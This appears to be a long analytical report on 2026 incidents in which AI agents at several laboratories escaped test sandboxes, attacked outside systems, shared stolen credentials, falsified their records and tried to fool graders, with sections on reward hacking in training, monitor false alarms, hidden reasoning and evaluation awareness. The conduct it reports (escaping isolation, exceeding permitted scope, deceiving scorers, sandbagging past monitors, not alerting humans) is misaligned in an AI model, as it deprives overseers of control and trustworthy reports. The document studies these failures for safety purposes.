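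With the production safeguards off, there was often no other defence if isolation failed. Anthropic concedes that it had largely been relying on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In April it had started a company-wide security effort that set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services, the kind of service through which isolation failed at OpenAI. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, Anthropic only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

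### What extra layers are worth

Suppose a test environment has three layers of defence, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets through all three with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one cause that all three share, such as a stolen administrator login. This shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000, and makes all three layers fail together. The remaining failures are still independent, and the probability that all three layers fail that way is 0.009³, or less than one in a million. The total is therefore about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times the one-in-a-million probability if all failures were independent.

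OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so 10,000 attempts is realistic. "Breach" here means an attempt that gets through every layer.

| Defence | Chance of a breach per attempt | Expected breaches in 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 100 | 100 | Practically certain |
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | About 1% |
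| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | Over 99.99% |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | About 64% |

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change the third row, because the shared cause would defeat that layer too. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help far more, but at least one breach in 10,000 attempts would still be more likely than not.

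These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published failure rates for the layers of a real laboratory. They also treat each attempt as independent, but a misconfigured connection is open either to every agent or to none. The risk of running many tests in a sound environment is therefore lower than the figure in the table, while the risk of running even a few in a faulty one is much higher.

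The calculation also fails when agents share discoveries. The one-in-a-million figure is for a single agent that must get through all three layers by itself, starting from nothing. If agents can leave notes, one of them will get through the first layer after about 100 attempts on average and write down how. Later agents can then start at the second layer, and eventually at the third. If the flaws they find aren't repaired in the meantime, the three layers hold for only about 300 attempts on average, instead of a million.

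Agents at OpenAI shared credentials and working techniques on a message board, and some of what they left behind outlasted the runs that produced it. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access without repeating the original break-in. At AISI, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the instructions. AISI's agents ran in sandboxes but could communicate through the open internet. Because earlier runs could influence later ones, the rate of one in five for Mythos 5 is not a reliable estimate of how often a fresh, isolated run would go wrong.

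In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, each instance of Claude worked alone. The connection was already open, so they had no layers to get through.

### The hundredfold reduction

A system prompt and a well-chosen set of tools can also work as a layer of defence, by making a model less likely to attack the systems that isolate it. OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym using ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the surrounding software that gives a model its tools). Preliminary experiments with the prompt and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, also showed that the rate can fall to less than 1% of what it is with the plainer prompts that researchers use.

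If the effect were real and general, it would matter a great deal. In the example with a shared cause, cutting attempts from 10,000 to 100 would reduce the expected number of breaches from about ten to 0.1, leaving roughly a 10% chance of any breach.

There are good reasons to discount the hundredfold reduction. OpenAI measured its own products, after the event, with a test designed around a failure it had already studied. It published the figures without the underlying rates or the number of runs. The comparison changes the prompt and the harness together, so readers can't tell which caused the reduction. A model might attack less because its instructions discourage it, or because the production software gives it fewer means. If the second explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about a cyber test that has to give the model a full set of tools. The reduction was also measured for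 one model on one benchmark, and might not hold for a more persistent model or a different task.

The result weakens one excuse for leaving the instructions out. A classifier that blocks hacking ruins a hacking test, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target need not. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. It now asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. A description can be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents. AISI's prompts also did not tell agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions.

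### Rebuilding the walls

OpenAI first blocked the route the agents had taken, cutting off its test environments' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removing the service from them completely. Its longer plan, published in August, bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, although they may still use a store of cached web pages for specific tasks. Untrusted model code must run inside virtual machines, which isolate it from the host computer more thoroughly than containers do. Two sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, limit what that code can reach. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services.

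The plan also aims to stop a compromised system from changing its own network limits. This is a response to an incident on 19 July, when agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, potentially exposing a small part of its internal test infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack the environments regularly, because an ordinary change to one system can open an unnoticed gap in another.

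The design accounts for common causes of failure, since it is based on the assumption that any single machine or service may be compromised. OpenAI has not published the details needed to tell whether its two network layers are independent, such as whether the same administrator accounts control both. Some common causes are difficult to remove regardless. An engineer who misunderstands what a test needs could misconfigure both layers, and a model that is good at finding software flaws threatens every layer made of software.

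Anthropic's reforms concentrate on outside testers, whom it asks to keep evaluations offline by default and to check the settings before each one. Before the real runs begin, the tester should have the model try to break out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. During the runs, a monitor given the scope of the exercise should end any run that exceeds it. Checking the connection would probably have caught the fault at Irregular. The rules depend on testers following them under the same tight deadlines as before.

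### Was it a rare coincidence?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

All three conditions were present most of the time at OpenAI, so it was not much of a coincidence that they occurred together. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. The agents had been exchanging messages since May.

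The same conditions arose at AISI in the same month, in a different test that mostly used another company's model. Agents worked persistently on a hard challenge, a faulty prompt in some runs led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, and one agent left messages that others used. Anthropic's incidents had two of these three conditions. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and in at least two cases the model could not reach its intended target.

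METR had been collecting examples of this sort of behaviour before July. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR gathered them for a risk assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the resulting report to May.

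The 44 cases come from three sources. METR picked 18 from its own capability evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. It found another 24 by searching public documents with an AI agent, and participating companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Another model then scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits.

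METR's (2026) count of 44 cases of overreach shows that the behaviour occurred, but it is a misleading measure of how often. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses as well as how its models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Most importantly for isolation, the 44 cases include more than sandbox escapes, because METR also counts getting around safeguards and using resources the agent was not meant to have.

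OpenAI's description fits the scale of the attack better. No other published case involves hundreds of agents working together, or a chain of previously unknown flaws. The other cases are also not all independent evidence, because Anthropic's, Meta's and one of OpenAI's happened in the same firm's environments.

The failures cluster in 2026 partly because people started looking for them. Anthropic would not have searched its transcripts in July without OpenAI's disclosure, and other organisations may have similar cases from earlier years in transcripts nobody has read. The models had also changed. Irregular says that incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. If older models could not keep working that long, flaws in their isolation could have gone unnoticed for years.

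This explanation fits the 20 September escape at OpenAI better than a rare coincidence does. The escape required a configuration mistake but no swarm of agents, and it happened less than four weeks after the company published its reforms.

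## How do training and testing produce the behaviour that controls must stop?

An agent can get out of its sandbox through an open connection or a shared login. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of why it looks for a way out, because training can strengthen a habit of breaking limits along with useful habits.

### How a reward strengthens the wrong habit

OpenAI found an example when it reviewed the training of the models that attacked Hugging Face. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and check whether its own version gave the same results. The agent found a flaw that let it access the original directly, and copied the library into its answer. The answer earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

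That task had an honest solution. The pressure is stronger when a task has none, and the habit can then develop in five steps:

1. A task is broken or impossible, often because a file is missing or a tool doesn't work.
2. The model fails by the intended route and searches its surroundings for another.
3. In one attempt among many, an unintended route works.
4. The grader, which checks the result and not the method, gives a reward.
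5. Training makes the successful steps more likely, in this task and possibly in others.

Another of OpenAI's training tasks followed this pattern. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored widely and found that its browser had administrator rights it did not need. It used them to change the time, and it too earned a reward.

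Training can quickly make a rare forbidden behaviour common. Suppose an agent is given a broken task in which only a forbidden route earns a reward, and it takes that route in one attempt out of 100. If each round of training doubles the odds of a rewarded approach relative to an unrewarded one, the forbidden route accounts for about 24% of attempts after five rounds and 91% after ten. On a sound task, the intended route earns rewards too, so the forbidden one has no such advantage.

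The model may also learn a narrower habit of looking for another way whenever the normal tools fail. This habit barely hurts its performance on sound tasks, so even a small share of broken tasks could sustain it. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. The company says it tries to repair faulty tasks but cannot guarantee that every problem in such large training runs has a proper solution.

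Penalising every shortcut would not solve the problem. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and a programmer who finds existing code instead of rewriting it is often doing the job well. The grader has to distinguish clever shortcuts from forbidden ones, even though both can produce the same answer.

### What OpenAI measured

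After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and answers in millions of attempts from past training and evaluation runs. Cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models involved. In one run that contributed to the main model, agents also probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training with a collaboration tool, in which agents earned rewards by working together.

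We would expect these trends if rewards were strengthening the behaviour. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it may probe more just because it is better at spotting openings. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar run that left out the faulty tasks, and its chart of probing covers only part of one run.

The ExploitGym figures concern the task rather than the training. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

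A gap that large cannot be due to chance, but unsolved tasks are not the same as impossible ones. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, which is more than the share nobody has solved. This is probably because OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so a model could pass an impossible task in some other way. Agents also spend longer on unsolved tasks, which gives them more time to come across a message board.

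METR's reading of individual transcripts makes the link to impossible tasks more convincing. The agent that started the main board had already found that it could create folders in Artifactory. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask other agents for ideas.

Still, most agents with an unsolved task probably never joined the main board. If "tens of thousands" of agents means 20,000, which is a low reading, and OpenAI spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents joined the board in total.

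Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent before it had to finish. The company found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to break rules without making it more willing to do so. If an agent has a 2% chance of trying a forbidden method in any given hour, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 hours is about 45%.

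OpenAI set the reasoning limits itself, so this result is closer to an experiment than the training trends are. The result is weaker because OpenAI did not say whether agents at each level had the same mix of models and tasks.

### Training a model on faulty tasks

An Anthropic experiment provides better evidence about cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had already cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. Each environment is a task with its own tools and grader. Anthropic then ran the resulting model through simulations based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion and the AISI incidents.

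The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

Unlike OpenAI's trends, this evidence includes a comparison with the earlier version, which supports the view that rewarded cheating can lead to much more serious misconduct. But the 80 environments were chosen because models could cheat in them, so they offered far more opportunities to cheat than ordinary training does. In the simulations, another language model invented the results of every action, so the model being tested never dealt with a real network. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its own incidents,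 but it does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

### A warning acted on during training

In February 2026, months before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some training tasks did mention one, and the behaviour had spread from those tasks to the others. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers to its answers.

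Neither habit was dangerous in itself, but staff recognised both as signs of reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it had learned the behaviour, and changed the environments before continuing. At OpenAI in May, by contrast, a team saw agents break an explicit limit on internet access, but the access continued.

Anthropic published this account in August, after its own incidents had come to light, and did not say who made the decision or how long it took. The reversal dealt with particular habits but did not make the model safe in general. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview had taken reckless actions, including searching for users' login details.

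By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A person had to review each one that the automated tools flagged, and the backlog grew. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use and returned them to training only after repairing them. The faults included broken tasks and wrong settings as well as opportunities to cheat, so the 10% figure does not measure how often models cheated. The true share of faulty environments could also be higher, because Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

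The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and was at least the second such accident. Its criticism of the company's processes is fair. Anthropic's staff responded well to a strange habit they could see in the same model's output, but they did not prevent a fault in the training system itself.

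OpenAI now plans to make something similar to the February reversal a standing rule. In August it committed to severity thresholds that determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the training run or deals with it before the next run.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

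In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's research paper, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. A large part of the attack was an attempt to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched it on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

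METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most mentioned both, with 97 showing an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts. METR did not check these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate, so it and OpenAI disagree mostly about emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to deceive the grader.

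On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research also described the behaviour as score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme. METR's findings support this. When the agents reasoned about tampering with their transcripts, they were targeting the automated scorer and only very rarely people.

Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents. Many of them believed their own score was already lost, so they risked less than it seems, but a model that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. A habit of cooperation learned in training, as OpenAI suggests, would explain this behaviour better. METR did not investigate how training had shaped the models.

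The agents understood the rules. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and METR found that they often described their actions as unintended. It found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR based this finding on a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it cannot say how many agents reasoned this way.

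Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

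### Test design, security or alignment?

In its first account of its incidents, in July, Anthropic stressed that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment. This fit the company's early view that the failure was mainly operational. The diagnosis determines whether a laboratory repairs the test, its containment or the model.

Test design clearly contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI's tests included impossible tasks, and Anthropic's included false and incomplete prompts. At least one of Anthropic's models also tried to abandon its task and could not, which left it with little to do but continue. Laboratories can correct these faults with little effort by checking that a task is solvable, stating its limits and giving the model a way to stop or report a problem.

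But a faulty test does not explain why agents at OpenAI broke a rule they had understood. Anthropic tested how much the circumstances mattered in its own incidents by rerunning its models from points partway through the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models saw.

| Model | What it did in the incident | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package while stating that the internet was simulated | Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference; only unambiguous evidence made it stop |
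| Internal research model | Attacked a company, then stopped on realising that it was real | Continued the attack in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |

Better instructions might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but they look less promising for Mythos 5, which also judged the evidence differently depending on its situation. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the history of the task. Rep. Casar's office objected to a model that "reasons its way past its own correct conclusion".

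The internal model looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped, but after the reruns Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic ran several models on the same simulated exercise, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The test was equally faulty for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could be lower. In OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, the model stayed the same while its instructions and software changed, so both the model and the test evidently matter.

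The attempts became incidents because security failed. Proper isolation would have stopped Anthropic's models and might have contained OpenAI's. But isolation only limits what an agent can reach. AISI's agents caused trouble through an internet connection they were allowed to use, and many useful agents will need internet access.

The case for an alignment failure is therefore strong, but reinforcement learning on faulty tasks may not explain all of it. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The bias appeared in training transcripts but, unlike the probing at OpenAI, did not become more common as training went on. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Rewarded shortcuts may better explain why a model looks for a way round an obstacle than why its reasoning is biased towards concluding that nobody will be hurt.

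Repairing every test would not fix a model that behaves well only when a task can be solved. Customers often give agents tasks with missing files, dead links or passwords that no longer work, and such a model will eventually encounter one. Anthropic has therefore added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see what a model does when it should give up.

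## Why are warning signs hard to detect and recognise?

Warning signs are harder to detect in daily operation than in a pre-release test, where staff study one model on one exercise and know roughly what to look for. In daily operation, a laboratory has to find a few dangerous runs among an enormous number of harmless ones, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

### Rare events

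Suppose agents at a laboratory complete a million runs a day, and ten of the runs are seriously dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag nine dangerous runs and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. Only about one in 112 of the alarms staff receive would be real.

Even a monitor that wrongly flags just one harmless run in 1,000 will produce mostly false alarms, because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. At that rate, it raises about 100 false alarms for every dangerous run. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 111,000.

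If a second review keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 18 alarms a day remain, of which eight are real. At ten minutes per alarm, staff spend three hours a day checking them instead of 168. But the review also discards one real alarm, so the laboratory misses about two dangerous runs a day instead of one.

| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Dangerous runs missed |
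|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% | About 1,009 | 9 | 1 |
| The same monitor with a second review | About 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Stricter monitor that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.01% | About 107 | 7 | 3 |
| Monitor that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | About 50,000 | 9 | 1 |
| The 5% monitor with a second review | About 508 | 8 | 2 |

The last two rows assume that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, the rate METR set for a test monitor in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). That rate may suit an experiment, but it would be unworkable for a laboratory with a million runs a day. The other rates are invented, and the second review may be less accurate than the table assumes. If it uses the same evidence as the monitor, it may dismiss the real alarms that are hardest to interpret.

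The calculation also treats each dangerous run as a separate event, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor caught 1% of dangerous runs, and its misses were independent of each other, it would have had a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of them. The rarity of dangerous runs therefore can't explain why OpenAI missed the attack. Either no suitable monitor was running on those runs, or the agents' behaviour did not stand out.

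### Dangerous behaviour that looks normal

OpenAI reports that the classifiers in its products would have flagged the ExploitGym agents' output as unsafe. But they would presumably also have flagged an agent that attacked only its assigned target. The useful warning sign was that agents were attacking something outside the task, and a monitor can recognise this only if it is given information about what the task allows.

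The number of warning signs a monitor finds also depends on the definition it uses. METR had an AI classifier search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that wanted to tamper with their own records. It found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested, whereas earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%.

METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of their records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though all the cases it saw were small. Its classifiers missed several other cases, including one involving the agent that had started the main message board. METR already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and it spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on the investigation, or about $300 per transcript, a level of scrutiny that no laboratory could apply to every run.

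OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR says the transcripts OpenAI gave it contained false outputs, but also showed the agents preparing them. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI considers a log intact as long as it shows the preparations.

### Alarm fatigue

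If the imaginary laboratory sent all 1,009 alarms to its engineers, they would close about 111 false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, they would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. People who face too many alarms, especially false ones, pay less attention to them, which is called alarm fatigue.

Hospitals have studied the problem for years because intensive care monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate or another measurement crosses a limit. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false and nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Some nurses wrongly ignored alarms or turned them off. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related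 patient deaths, though alarm fatigue may not have caused all of them.

Estimates of the false-alarm rate vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false, and another in which only 16.9% of alarms correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in the machine. Part of the difference probably comes from how studies define a false alarm. A monitor may correctly report a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds, so nobody needs to act on it. Such alarms still contribute to fatigue, because staff also learn from them that they can safely ignore the sound.

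Many hospitals have responded by downgrading some alarms or widening the limits that trigger them. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* warns that wider limits make the monitor less sensitive to real changes in the patient, and that hospitals lack follow-up data on whether this is safe. Similarly, the stricter monitor in the table cuts the number of alarms by almost nine-tenths but misses three dangerous runs a day instead of one.

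A hospital or laboratory has to know how many of its alarms are false before it can choose a sensible alarm limit, and finding out takes a lot of work. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data from 461 intensive-care patients, and nurse scientists labelled 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand. Labelling agents' runs would probably take longer, because a run can last many hours and the reviewer has to know what the agent's instructions allowed.

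AI laboratories have an advantage over hospitals because they can have a model, which doesn't get tired, review alarms first. In the example, engineers would then see 18 alarms a day, nearly half of them real, and could take each one seriously. But a model that misjudges one alarm may misjudge every alarm of the same kind. It is also unclear whether fatigue affected OpenAI's staff in June, when they advised that a suspicious run could continue. The company has not said how many alerts they were handling.

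### Runs that nobody monitors

Before July, OpenAI mostly monitored the reasoning of the coding agents its staff used. These agents probably seemed more dangerous than research runs because they work on real company code, while research runs were supposed to be isolated. As a result, OpenAI's monitoring was weakest in training and testing, where models were unfinished and many safeguards were off.

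Even after the intrusion, not all of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. METR and Redwood Research estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

Incomplete coverage adds to the misses in the earlier example. The monitor and the second review together find 81% of the dangerous runs they receive. If they receive only 75% to 94% of all runs, they find about six to eight of the ten dangerous ones, assuming these are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored runs. If all ten are unmonitored, the laboratory finds none of them, however good its monitor is.

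The estimate describes the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system while the reviewers were there. In August the company set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported "universal monitoring" of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, during internal development and use. The company had also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

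Coverage doesn't help if the monitor has weaknesses. METR and Redwood's review, published on 22 October, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not have made it very hard to detect and shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to detect and shut down within months. The companies could redact information or withdraw without explanation,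 and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central.

### Would today's monitor have caught the intrusion?

OpenAI plausibly claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first extracted credentials from one of Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so the monitor would have had to page the team before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been getting onto the internet for more than 52 hours and using the new message board for more than 36 hours.

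The agents had also written openly about what they were doing. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, and METR found that they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even while falsifying the record of their actions. A monitor that read their reasoning needed to recognise deception by only one of them.

But OpenAI made the claim after studying the intrusion, and it has not said how much of what it learned went into the live monitor. If OpenAI used those lessons in the monitor, catching the same intrusion is a weak test of whether the monitor would catch something new.

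The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged the team about every hacking test would have met the deadline too, but staff would soon have stopped taking it seriously. The same objection applies to auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested, but did not report how many harmless actions it would have flagged.

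OpenAI could test the monitor more fairly by running a version from before the investigation on all of July's research runs and publishing the total number of pages. METR could not test this because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The escape on 20 September is better evidence, since a monitor detected it as it happened and nobody knew the outcome in advance. However, it is only one case, and nobody can count the escapes that monitors missed.

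If OpenAI is right, its main detection failure in July was that it did not monitor models' reasoning in the runs that mattered, although it already knew how to. Even if monitoring had triggered an alert, someone would still have had to act on it.

### Reasoning that is missing or misleading

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it plans to do. In 2025, models often did. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models wrote things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that a second model could read the reasoning and flag the plan.

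OpenAI tried penalising such thoughts during training and found that most of the misbehaviour continued while the model learned to hide its intent. Suppose a model cheats in two attempts but mentions the cheating in its reasoning in only one. If the grader penalises the mention but does not detect the cheating itself, the silent attempt earns the higher reward, and training strengthens silent cheating. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

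Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally graded their models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's response to OpenAI's account, raises the concern that companies lack the organisational practices to catch such errors before they affect several frontier models.

OpenAI measures "monitorability", or how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It has published much of its test suite and added results for older models, going back to o3, so that researchers can follow the trend. The trend worsened sharply in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models.

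Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It is also better at controlling what it writes there, scoring 60.9% against Sol's 16.1%, according to the trade news site Forkast. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

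These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can, but not that it tends to in ordinary work. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. On harder tasks, a model that has to write out its steps would still reveal them to a monitor. This is reassuring only while models need to write out their steps, and a more capable model may be able to do harder tasks without writing much.

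More recent evidence is less precise. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of them said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the monitors. The report gives no rates and does not name the models. It points in the same direction as the Astra results, but it can't show how far the problem has grown since September.

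### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes bad behaviour in tests a less reliable warning sign. In an experimental training run that OpenAI reported in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Like monitoring of a model's reasoning, measurements of test awareness can miss what the model doesn't write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts cases in which the model's written reasoning discusses how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This count leaves out cases in which the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. If a model's reasoning reveals less, a low count could mean that the model is less aware of tests or only that it writes about them less often.

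The same difficulty affects some of OpenAI's main evidence that Astra is safer than Sol. The company simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 runs, and the monitor can detect the misbehaviour from the reasoning in 80 of the first model's runs but only 38 of the second's. The second model would get about 53% fewer flags despite misbehaving just as often.

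OpenAI's behavioural tests are more convincing on this point because they depend less on what a model writes. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid an extra flag in the software around the test, where a well-behaved model should not look. Sol made a substantial attempt to get the flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. In another test, models encountered a warning or were denied access while working on a task. Sol tried to get around the warning or denial in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

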